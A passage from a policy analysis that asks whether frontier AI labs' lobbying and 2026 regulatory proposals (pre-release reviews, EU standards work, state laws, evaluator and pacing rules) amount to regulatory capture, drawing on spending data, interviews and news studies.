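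- Officials design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

So the labs have a formal role in designing the procedure but not in setting the threshold. Enterprise DNA is also wrong that the order requires developers to notify the government, since the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials may still have informally asked the labs where to set the threshold. The benchmarking process is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

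The labs had plenty of opportunity to give advice. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements to test unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements, and the centre had completed more than 40 assessments. These agreements bring officials closer to the labs, but they also give the government its own test results, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on what the labs report.

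On 4 August, companies went to Washington to review a draft of the White House's framework for evaluating AI models. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies. But a source in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the document published. It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

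A company that has read the framework can prepare for it while still training a model, whereas a new entrant has to guess which models the framework covers and what the government will want to see. This gives the companies with access an advantage even if none of them asked for changes, and even if officials keep the text secret purely for security reasons.

The framework reportedly covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. On the theory of raising rivals' costs, incumbents should dislike this, because their open-weight competitors escape the 30-day review. But Nolan reports that some in the industry worry that customers will prefer models the government has examined, and that developers of open-weight models have no clear way to get theirs examined. If so, the framework could hurt those developers by reducing demand for their models without raising their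 costs. It is too early to say which effect is larger.

The labs have not always gotten their way. In June the government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days. De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, suspects that labs have cooperated mainly because resisting would hurt them more than cooperating. An industry that had captured this process would be unlikely to have designed it to include such shutdowns, though a lab that fears one also has a strong reason to take part in the process.

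The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. A lab could therefore benefit from narrow criteria even if they had no effect on its rivals.

Less formal bodies also produce guidance. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, set up a consortium on AI safety in 2024 whose members include labs, universities and civil-society groups. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes technical reports on how to test models and manage their risks. Neither can issue binding rules, but California's SB 53 requires developers to address "industry-consensus best practices", and a document on which the leading labs agree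 is an obvious place to look for them. A forum of incumbents could therefore affect what the law requires of companies that never joined it.

### Would the proposed remedies work?

The remedy Europe has tried longest is public funding for underrepresented groups. The Commission gives the four official stakeholder organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, not only AI. The organisations can argue and propose text in the working groups, but they can't vote on the result.

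More money would help with some problems. One non-profit expert waited nine months for access to documents, and experts generally pay for their own travel. But paying for a group to attend doesn't give it the technical knowledge to contradict a lab about how a test performs. For that, the EU would have to fund people who can run the tests themselves, including at SC 42, where they are scarcest and where many of JTC 21's texts begin.

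If standards bodies published minutes recording who proposed each clause and who objected, researchers could compare the final text with the companies' requests and better judge whether companies capture standards. At present, someone who suspects that a clause came from one company's internal policy has no way to show it.

Secrecy may make an engineer more willing to admit a flaw in an employer's product, and it helps protect the sale of documents, from which CEN and CENELEC get some income. Neither benefit is a good reason to hide which company an expert works for. The committee could publish affiliations and proposed amendments but keep its discussions private, which would protect candour and still leave a record of who wanted each change.

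Conflict-of-interest rules are harder to get right. The Commission requires members of its own expert groups to declare that they have no conflict, but it rejects applying the same rules to JTC 21. They would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and the committee would lose much of its technical knowledge. That is a good reason not to exclude companies, but it doesn't apply to Corporate Europe Observatory's more modest request that consultants disclose their clients. Consultants could keep their seats, and everyone else could judge whether seven similar opinions came from seven independent people.

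The Commission could also write the rules itself. Article 41 of the AI Act allows it to issue "common specifications" to replace inadequate harmonised standards. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so for now, but would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. Common specifications would move the decision from a private committee to the Commission, which would have to answer for the result.

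But officials would still need to learn what is technically possible, and they would probably ask many of the same companies. The EU's Code of Practice had independent chairs, and providers still got meetings that nobody else did. Moving the work to a public body would therefore do little about unequal access unless that body published its meetings and the comments it received. The Commission's power to write the text itself may be most useful as a threat, because it gives companies less reason to hold up work at JTC 21.

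In the United States, the obvious first step would be to publish the threshold for pre-release security review. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that such review is reasonable in principle and that the tests may need to stay classified. She cites export control as a precedent. For decades the government has published the encryption key lengths and hardware speeds that bring a product under the rules, while keeping its assessment methods secret. She suggests a similar public threshold for AI, based on computing power or capabilities, which officials would update as models change.

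A computing threshold would be easy for an entrant to check but might miss a small model that is unusually good at hacking. A capability threshold would catch that model, but a developer could design its training or its own tests to keep the model just below the threshold. Officials could deal with both problems by using the public threshold only to decide which models to review, and the classified tests to decide which are dangerous. An entrant would then at least know before release whether to expect a review. Currently, only companies that have seen the framework can know this.

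## What have the labs lobbied for since 2023?

Most of the labs' lobbying since 2023 has been for weaker rules, though OpenAI began by asking for very strict ones and Anthropic has backed laws that other labs opposed. A lab would lobby for weak rules or none if it wanted to be left alone, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture if the lobbying succeeds at the public's expense. If it wanted to burden its competitors, it would lobby for demanding rules that it already met.

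### A licence in Washington, lighter duties in Brussels

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license developers whose models exceeded a certain level of capability, and be able to withdraw the licence from any that broke its safety standards. This is about as close as a lab has come to asking for the control over entry that Stigler described. Altman added that the rules should not hold back smaller companies, open-source developers or researchers. But they would have needed a licence once they reached the frontier, which is also when they would start to compete with OpenAI.

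OpenAI had asked for much less in Europe. In September 2022 it sent EU officials a paper about the draft AI Act. In the paper, which Time magazine published the following June, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its best-known language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, although some customers might put it to risky uses. On that view, the heaviest duties belong to the companies that use a model rather than the one that makes it. The text that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. This was what OpenAI wanted, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for it too, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's paper contributed.

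Small European developers also wanted lighter rules. The French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha persuaded their governments to resist the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Two interviewees told Wei and colleagues that Cédric O, a former French minister who had joined Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would exempt the company. The entrants and the incumbents were therefore on the same side, which is not what we would expect if the incumbents had been trying to raise their rivals' costs.

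Altman's two requests may be compatible, because he wanted licences for future models far more capable than GPT-3. A better test is how OpenAI reacted when a legislature proposed strict rules for only the most capable models.

### State laws

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan and be able to shut a model down, with possible penalties if a model caused a disaster. It did not require a licence. OpenAI opposed the bill and said that Congress should set the rules. Google registered as "oppose unless amended" and Meta as having "concerns". Altman, who had earlier proposed licensing to a Senate committee, told another one in May 2025 that it would be disastrous to require government approval before a company could release a powerful model. If the licensing proposal was meant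 to keep out competitors, OpenAI did not pursue it for long.

Anthropic's position was "support if amended". In July 2024 it asked the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, to drop the parts that would have let the state punish a developer before anything had gone wrong. Wiener accepted several of its proposals in August. The amended bill dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and let the attorney general sue over poor safety practices only if harm had happened or was imminent. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

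The amendment is much better evidence of influence than a meeting log, because the draft changed after a lab's submission and in the direction the lab had asked for. It weakened the law for every developer covered. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew enough about preventing AI disasters to prescribe how to do it, so the state should hold companies responsible for results. But a lawsuit after a catastrophe comes too late for the victims, and a company that could go bankrupt has less to fear from one. Whether the amendment went against the public interest depends on whether these objections outweigh Anthropic's argument.

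Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed SB 1047, a strict bill that OpenAI and Google opposed. xAI was then about a year old and trying to catch up with both companies.

In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's disclosure law. That August, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom suggesting that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had signed both, so the proposal would have saved it money. It would have done little to hurt new entrants, who could also sign the Code, although a federal agency might not have time to test a small company's models.

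Trade associations did most of the public lobbying against New York's RAISE Act. They included the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, and Tech:NYC, which represents those three and Microsoft. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who led its policy work, also criticised the bill, partly because he thought its fines could endanger smaller companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the act in December 2025, after the governor negotiated amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

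The labs took the following positions on four measures. A dash marks a company that took no prominent public position.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Overriding state AI laws | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leaned in favour after amendments | Endorsed | Opposed the 2025 moratorium | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Opposed | Supported | Signed |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | — | Supported, with a light federal framework | Signed |
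| Meta | Raised concerns | Called it a step in the right direction after it passed | Supported | Refused to sign |
| xAI | Musk endorsed it | — | — | Signed the safety chapter only |

### Overriding the states

A US federal statute can override, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. OpenAI, Google and Meta supported pre-emption. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the moratorium too blunt, although Anthropic said it would prefer one national standard. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

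There is a respectable argument for a single national law. Complying with fifty sets of state rules requires a lot of lawyers, and small developers can least afford them. By that reasoning, pre-emption would lower entrants' costs more than incumbents', so it would be an odd goal for a company hoping to keep entrants out. But Congress had no comparable safety law ready to replace the state ones, so the moratorium would have left frontier labs with almost no binding American rules on catastrophic risk.

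OpenAI made a related offer in March 2025, proposing regulatory relief in return for collaboration with the federal government, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). That same month, OpenAI recommended banning the models of DeepSeek, a foreign rival.

Anthropic has campaigned for tighter export controls on advanced chips, which would make it harder for Chinese labs to train competing models. Like a ban on DeepSeek, these controls would raise rivals' costs far more directly than a testing standard could. Both companies cite national security, which may well be their real reason. Neither measure is an oversight standard, but a lab that can get this kind of help has less need to use safety rules against foreign competitors.

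### Lobbying expenditure

OpenAI and Anthropic now spend more on federal lobbying than they ever have. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter, they spent $1.97 million and $1.2 million, according to Quartz (2026). In the third, they spent $2.11 million and $1.53 million, according to company disclosures reported in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Over the nine months, Anthropic spent more than $5.6 million and OpenAI about $3.7 million.

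Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than the AI labs do. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts Meta's third-quarter spending at $5.9 million, more than Anthropic spent in all three quarters. In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. These companies also lobby on subjects such as child safety and competition law, and their disclosures don't separate out spending on AI lobbying.

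Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* tries to separate AI lobbying from other lobbying, and calculates that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. The total is much larger than the two labs' own lobbying budgets, and it comes from every kind of client, including companies that only use AI.

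The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the third-quarter lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at $7.5 million, but the three disclosed figures add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Nvidia did use a different method from the other two, so its figure is not strictly comparable with theirs, but this doesn't obviously explain the $1.7 million gap.

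The subjects listed on the forms are slightly more informative than the amounts. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic lobbied in the second quarter on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other subjects. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reports that OpenAI's subjects in the third quarter included cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Antitrust protection could let labs warn each other about a dangerous flaw, but also agree on a common standard without risking a lawsuit like Carlon's.

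Exame notes that the subjects a company lobbied on and the sums it spent don't show which side it took or whether it won. The federal totals also leave out lobbying in California and New York, where the laws on frontier models passed.

### Election money

Election spending reveals more about what the donors want. Arab 48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026) relays an investigation by The Intercept into two opposing networks of political committees. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with support from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from investors in the company, favours light regulation. Public First, which began some months later to oppose it, favours stricter rules. Amodei gave Public First's network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to the network, on condition that the money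 did not go to election activity.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, more than five times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in nine months. In New York's 12th congressional district, spending for and against Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate who had written the RAISE Act, came to $21.3 million. A company that thought the act would hurt its competitors more than itself would have had no reason to punish Bores for writing it.

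Brockman's donations are not OpenAI's, and an investor in several AI companies may care more about the start-ups among them than about OpenAI. Still, people with a great deal of OpenAI stock are paying to elect opponents of strict regulation, and they probably don't think strict regulation would make that stock more valuable.

In 2025, Meta announced its own political committees, with tens of millions of dollars to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told reporters that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation, according to a Spanish-language report by Infobae. His claim leaves out the money from Anthropic and Amodei.

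The networks' spending fell to about $8.5 million in the period before the November general election, and only about 5% of their direct spending went to competitive general-election races. The Intercept links the decline to growing public objections to new data centres and to fears about AI's effect on jobs and its use of energy and natural resources. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 3,000 likely voters, about three-quarters said support from an AI-linked committee would make them less inclined to vote for a candidate.

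### What policy experts were afraid of

When Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, most of these fights had not yet begun. Two interviewees had worked in Congress, five were researchers, and the rest worked for civil-society groups or think tanks in the United States, the EU and the UK. Wei and colleagues showed them a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The most common answers were:

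- agenda-setting, in 15 interviews, such as persuading officials that regulation would lose America a race with China;
- advocacy, in 13, which includes private meetings, dinners and briefings;
- academic capture, in 10, for example by funding university research;
- information management, in 9, which means withholding awkward facts or publicising flattering ones;
- status, in 7, where officials defer to people they regard as brilliant or important;
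- media capture, also in 7, for example through sponsored articles and events.

These numbers show how many interviews there were in which each channel came up as important. They don't measure how often companies used it or whether it changed a policy. Showing interviewees a list of methods probably prompted some of their answers. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not choose their interviewees at random.

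The interviewees mainly feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those were sceptical. One, a think-tank executive, said that labs were not yet trying to create barriers to entry because they had not managed to commercialise their products. That reason no longer applies, since Bloomberg Government now counts OpenAI and Anthropic among the most highly valued start-ups in history. The other, an economist, thought that such barriers mattered little when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

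A former congressional staffer, whose view was closer to Dickinson's, suggested that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law to avoid new compliance spending while forcing competitors "to be operating at that level". The think-tank executive worried that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's would in effect set the agenda for regulation. SB 53 later did much of what the two had described, although its revenue threshold spares many of the competitors the staffer had in mind.

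Wei and colleagues add that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private. If anything, the labs probably want less regulation than the table of their positions suggests.

### Counting capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looks for evidence of capture in news articles. Seven experts first developed a list of capture methods in weekly meetings over ten months. The final version has 27 methods in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over public debate and research. Two of the methods concern standards. In one, a consortium dictates practices without involving other stakeholders, and in the other, a dominant company dictates them alone.

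The researchers then applied the list to 100 articles. Twenty-five came from a collection they had shared among themselves. The other 75 were Reuters articles from the months around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. To choose them, the researchers narrowed 24,629 search results to 683 Reuters articles by words in the title, then to 181 by judging relevance and credibility, and drew a sample from those.

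Two people independently coded each of the 100 articles. They chose exactly the same methods for 21 articles, had at least one method in common for another 44, and had none in common for the other 35. Each pair then discussed their disagreements and agreed on final labels, dropping any that either coder thought had too little evidence. This left 249 instances. Discussion can correct oversights, but the coders initially agreed so little that a different pair might well have reached a different total.

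The total also depends on what counts as a method of capture. Birhane and colleagues include breaking copyright or privacy law and exaggerating what a technology can do. These may harm the public, but they aren't ways of steering a regulator. All 25 articles in the first group contained capture because the researchers had collected them for that purpose, while 11 of the 75 articles in the Reuters sample contained none.

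A sample of news articles also reflects what journalists can see and choose to report. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the Reuters articles. Most lobbying happens in private and a routine meeting is not news, so the low Reuters figure does not show that lobbying is rare. The articles also cannot show whether any of the 249 instances changed a law. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

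The study is more useful as a guide to the arguments companies make. In the 49 articles that gave a justification for capture, the most common were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape, followed by national interest and competitiveness. All four are arguments for fewer or weaker rules. An incumbent that wanted strict standards would be more likely to talk about danger and irresponsible competitors. However, coders who expected capture to mean deregulation might have missed such arguments, and the published totals cover the whole industry, not individual labs.

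### Sacks and Anthropic

The best-known accusation that a lab is using strict rules against competitors came from David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In October 2025 Clark published an essay about his fear of increasingly capable AI systems, and Sacks responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said Anthropic was principally responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

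Amodei replied a week later that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because they were among its most important customers. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said Anthropic had supported this exemption and proposed an early version of it. He also repeated that Anthropic would prefer a national standard to a collection of state laws.

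Sacks's claim about the state laws was weak. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it only days before the legislature passed it. Anthropic had also got SB 1047 weakened, and Clark had criticised the RAISE Act. Anthropic helped keep state regulation possible by opposing the moratorium, but 99 senators also voted against the moratorium.

Amodei's point about customers is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic could profit from start-ups that build products on Claude and still want to hold back those that try to replace it. SB 53's exemption for companies with lower revenue is good evidence that Anthropic did not support the law in order to keep out entrants. A new lab could raise billions from investors, train a model to rival Claude and still escape the law's heaviest duties until its revenue passed $500 million.

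The charge of fear-mongering is harder to settle because it concerns sincerity. Amodei co-wrote a widely read paper on AI accidents in 2016, when he worked at Google and before Anthropic existed. So his interest in the subject is older than his financial interest in Anthropic, though he could have come to exaggerate the dangers since. Anthropic also gains commercially from a reputation for safety. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that a large company may back regulation for political advantage when its competitors behave in unpopular ways. Such a company would be acting in its own interest, but it would not be trying to exclude anyone.

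### When the accusation is itself a lobbying tool

People who want no regulation have an incentive to warn of capture. If a lab's support for a law is taken as proof of capture, then only laws that every lab opposes are acceptable, and those are the hardest to pass. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests. Their examples include statements by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and later became a main funder of Leading the Future.

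They also cite Adler's article on Boston's taxi trade. According to its title, a "regulatory capture frame" helped legitimise deregulating the city's ride-for-hire industry. When people believe a regulator serves established companies, a newcomer that ignores the rules can present itself as the public's champion. Sacks, too, made his accusation while the White House was trying to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

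The risk of capture can also be a sincere reason for caution about regulation. Dickinson warns lawmakers that by rushing to protect the public from technology, they may expose the public to capture, a subtler and more lasting danger. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also cites the risk of capture in arguing against a central AI regulator, but concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades. It gives at least as much weight to the risk that other groups threatened by AI, such as lawyers, universities and media companies, might use a regulator to protect themselves.

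Opponents of strict rules sometimes accept industry influence. In a debate Chalfant (2026) organised in *Debatable*, Nathan Leamer, who heads a group affiliated with Leading the Future, called it a "dangerous fantasy" to regulate AI while keeping the people who build it at arm's length. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence, replied in effect that officials should collect information from AI companies but not let them write the rules. Leamer is right that officials need the labs' knowledge, but they need Anthropic's as much as OpenAI's, and Anthropic's advice isn't regulatory capture merely because it favours a law.

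The accusation of regulatory capture could still be true, even if an investor makes it for selfish reasons. The former congressional staffer who thought large companies might want their own practices made law wasn't speaking for a company that wanted to stop regulation.

### Which labs wanted what

Corrosive capture better describes what Meta sought. Meta raised concerns about SB 1047, supported overriding state laws, refused to sign the EU Code and paid for political committees to elect sympathetic candidates. It had a particular reason to dislike strict rules, because it had released the weights of many of its models and could not monitor how people used them. Google wanted much the same, but it worked more through trade associations and signed the Code.

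OpenAI is a harder case because Altman proposed a licence in 2023. For a few months that year, the theory of raising rivals' costs fitted the company well. From then until its proposals of September 2026, OpenAI mostly sought lighter rules, or rules that its existing commitments would satisfy. Its recommendation to ban DeepSeek was a plain attempt to exclude a competitor, but it did not rely on a standard.

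xAI has left too few traces for a confident judgement. Musk's support for SB 1047 is the opposite of what the theory predicts for an entrant, and could reflect his long-standing fear of AI, his quarrel with OpenAI, or both.

Anthropic doesn't fit either description well. It has supported more regulation than the other labs and has funded that cause, which is hard to reconcile with corrosive capture. But the laws it endorsed required little that it did not already do, and it helped remove the strictest parts of the one that required more. The laws also did little to burden its main competitors, since OpenAI, Google and Meta had published their own safety frameworks before SB 53 passed. The most plausible complaint is therefore that Anthropic helped set the legal minimum close to its existing practices when the public might have been better off with a higher one.

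Labs that wanted weak rules have also not always gotten them. Those that supported the moratorium lost by 98 votes, and SB 53 became law over OpenAI's objections. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after most of the industry had lobbied against it, but the reason he gave was that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were. A critic who calls the veto corrosive capture would have to show that the lobbying changed his decision and that the public lost a law worth having.

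## Do the labs' 2026 proposals match what they already do?

In 2025 Anthropic mostly supported laws that required labs to publish information, but by June 2026 it wanted stricter rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that each model pass technical tests and an audit, with a power to block or reverse the release of any model that failed. He wrote that disclosure had been the right demand while nobody knew what form the dangers would take, but that Anthropic's own Mythos Preview had since shown that models pose a real threat to computer security.

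Since September, Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for binding national rules and made more specific proposals. If they are trying to turn their own practices into law, each proposal should closely resemble what the company was already doing. Some do, but several of Anthropic's would force it to change its practices.

| Proposal | The lab's practice at the time | Does the proposal go further? |
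|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 12 September: evaluators inside every lab | Outside reviews of parts of its risk reports | Yes, though Anthropic had evaluators in place within five weeks |
| Anthropic, 30 November: risk assessments that cover internal training and use | Had begun to make them | Hardly |
| Anthropic, 30 November: compulsory outside testing, with a power to block models | Voluntary outside testing | Yes |
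| Anthropic, 30 November: a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successor | 14 days | Yes, four to six times as long |
| Anthropic, 30 November: no progress past set capability levels without matching safeguards | A six-week delay of its own choosing | Yes |
| OpenAI, 9 September: mandatory national rules based on capability | Its own framework, with two capability levels | Only by making such rules binding |
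| OpenAI, 21 September: international technical standards | Its own frameworks, which it had already offered as a contribution | Partly |
| OpenAI, 22 and 30 November: limits based on perplexity | Had tracked perplexity internally for years | Yes on the limits, no on the measure |
| OpenAI, 30 November: proof that developers can monitor a model before it passes the first limit | Safeguards at each of its two levels | Probably |

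### Anthropic's speed limit

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps, listed in The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. First, labs would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with nearly the same access as an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Altman promised on X that day that OpenAI would do the same, as the Financial Express reported in *'We must slow the pace'* (2026).

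Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. The risk assessment element is close to Anthropic's current practice. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, the assessments would cover training and internal use as well as release, and Anthropic had already begun to assess its models at those stages. The testing and auditing element goes further than current practice, because state agencies or licensed outsiders would do the testing and someone other than the lab could stop a model.

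The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic's rule keeps it out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes this rule as already in force, while InfoCom calls it a planned trial. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer delay of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

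A sixty-day wait would be a real burden for Anthropic. Amodei called a shorter delay of six weeks to its next model "very substantial", because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The comparison is not exact, since Anthropic's researchers could keep using older models during the wait, but being without the newest one would still hurt a company whose own AI does much of its research.

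Whether the wait would also hurt entrants depends on which models it covers. If the law applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own rule does, only the leader would have to wait, which is the opposite of raising rivals' costs. But if the law covered every model above a fixed level, an entrant reaching that level for the first time would have to wait to use its best model, while the leader could keep using its previous model, which might be just as good.

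Pacing is the least developed of the five elements. A regulator could block training or deployment when a model's capabilities passed certain thresholds and its safeguards had not kept up. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is delaying the start of its next model's main training run from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Freedom Bunker adds that Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it could flag misuse better. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the training delay, and that it would last longer if progress by January was poor.

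Anthropic had been less willing to apply the argument to its own plans when it prepared to sell shares to the public. It said in its filing with the US securities regulator that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. That may look hypocritical, but it is also consistent with a fear that competitors would undercut Anthropic if it slowed down alone. Either way, the pacing proposal can't be an attempt to make Anthropic's own practice compulsory.

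Anthropic's June framework would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The spending test would cover a well-funded new lab that SB 53 exempts because it has little revenue. This part of the framework looks most like a rule against rivals, because it would burden the entrants best able to challenge Anthropic. A rule about dangerous models should still cover those labs, since a model is no safer because its maker has not started selling it. University projects and small start-ups would stay exempt under either test.

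Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that rules designed for labs with large legal teams let incumbents write them and shut out competitors. A rule that covers only the largest developers can't raise costs for smaller ones until they grow large enough to be covered. His criticism would hold only if the duties deterred companies from growing that large.

### Liability and state law

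Amodei's November positions on liability and state law both disadvantage Anthropic in some way. He wrote that complying with an AI statute should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that companies should pay for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care. He also wanted a federal law to set mainly minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. An established company that wanted the law to require no more than its own practice would ask for compliance to protect it from lawsuits and for federal law to stop states from going further.

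Anthropic's private draft of a federal bill was less generous to the states. Anthropic gave the draft to a few congressional offices in September, and it leaked. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law, and that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought some of the wording was meant to prevent states from blocking dangerous AI systems. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing.

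Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the June framework into legislative language and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the text preserved state liability law and state rules on children and whistleblowers, and that Anthropic would revise it to leave states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators. He also said that the Commerce Department would ask a federal court to block a model, with an independent evaluator's assessment as support. This power is much weaker than an aviation regulator's power to ground an aircraft, because officials would have to win a case first.

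Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said in June that any override of state law should be "surgical". The draft bill would override more state law than that word suggests, and Amodei's November essay went less far. The bill is better evidence than either essay of what Anthropic would accept, since a congressional office can copy a bill into law. Wei and colleagues note that companies tend to support regulation less in private than in public, which fits this episode well. Still, Anthropic made its public position stricter after the criticism, and its next draft will show whether it was sincere about the change.

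### What OpenAI wants standardised

OpenAI has asked for mandatory safety rules in the United States but voluntary standards internationally. On 9 September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Twelve days later, OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which proposed international technical standards, including shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, rules on when humans must step in and review, and procedures for reporting incidents. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not intend a licensing scheme, compulsory testing before release or any approval of models. Each government would decide whether to put the standards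 into its own law.

Because governments could do that, the content matters even if nobody has to follow it at first. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and a companion document on regulatory duties, then says that the standards project Appia would take up "making those practices interoperable" across organisations and jurisdictions. Few statements by a lab come closer to what Dickinson alleged. The passage shows that OpenAI wants shared standards to work with its methods, but not that anyone has adopted them. A standards project would also have little to discuss unless its members shared their methods.

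On 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed two principles. First, there should be limits on how far AI exceeds human intelligence, though these could change as safety techniques improve. OpenAI had no such limits. Second, developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) already set two such thresholds. A model at High needed adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model at Critical also needed them during development.

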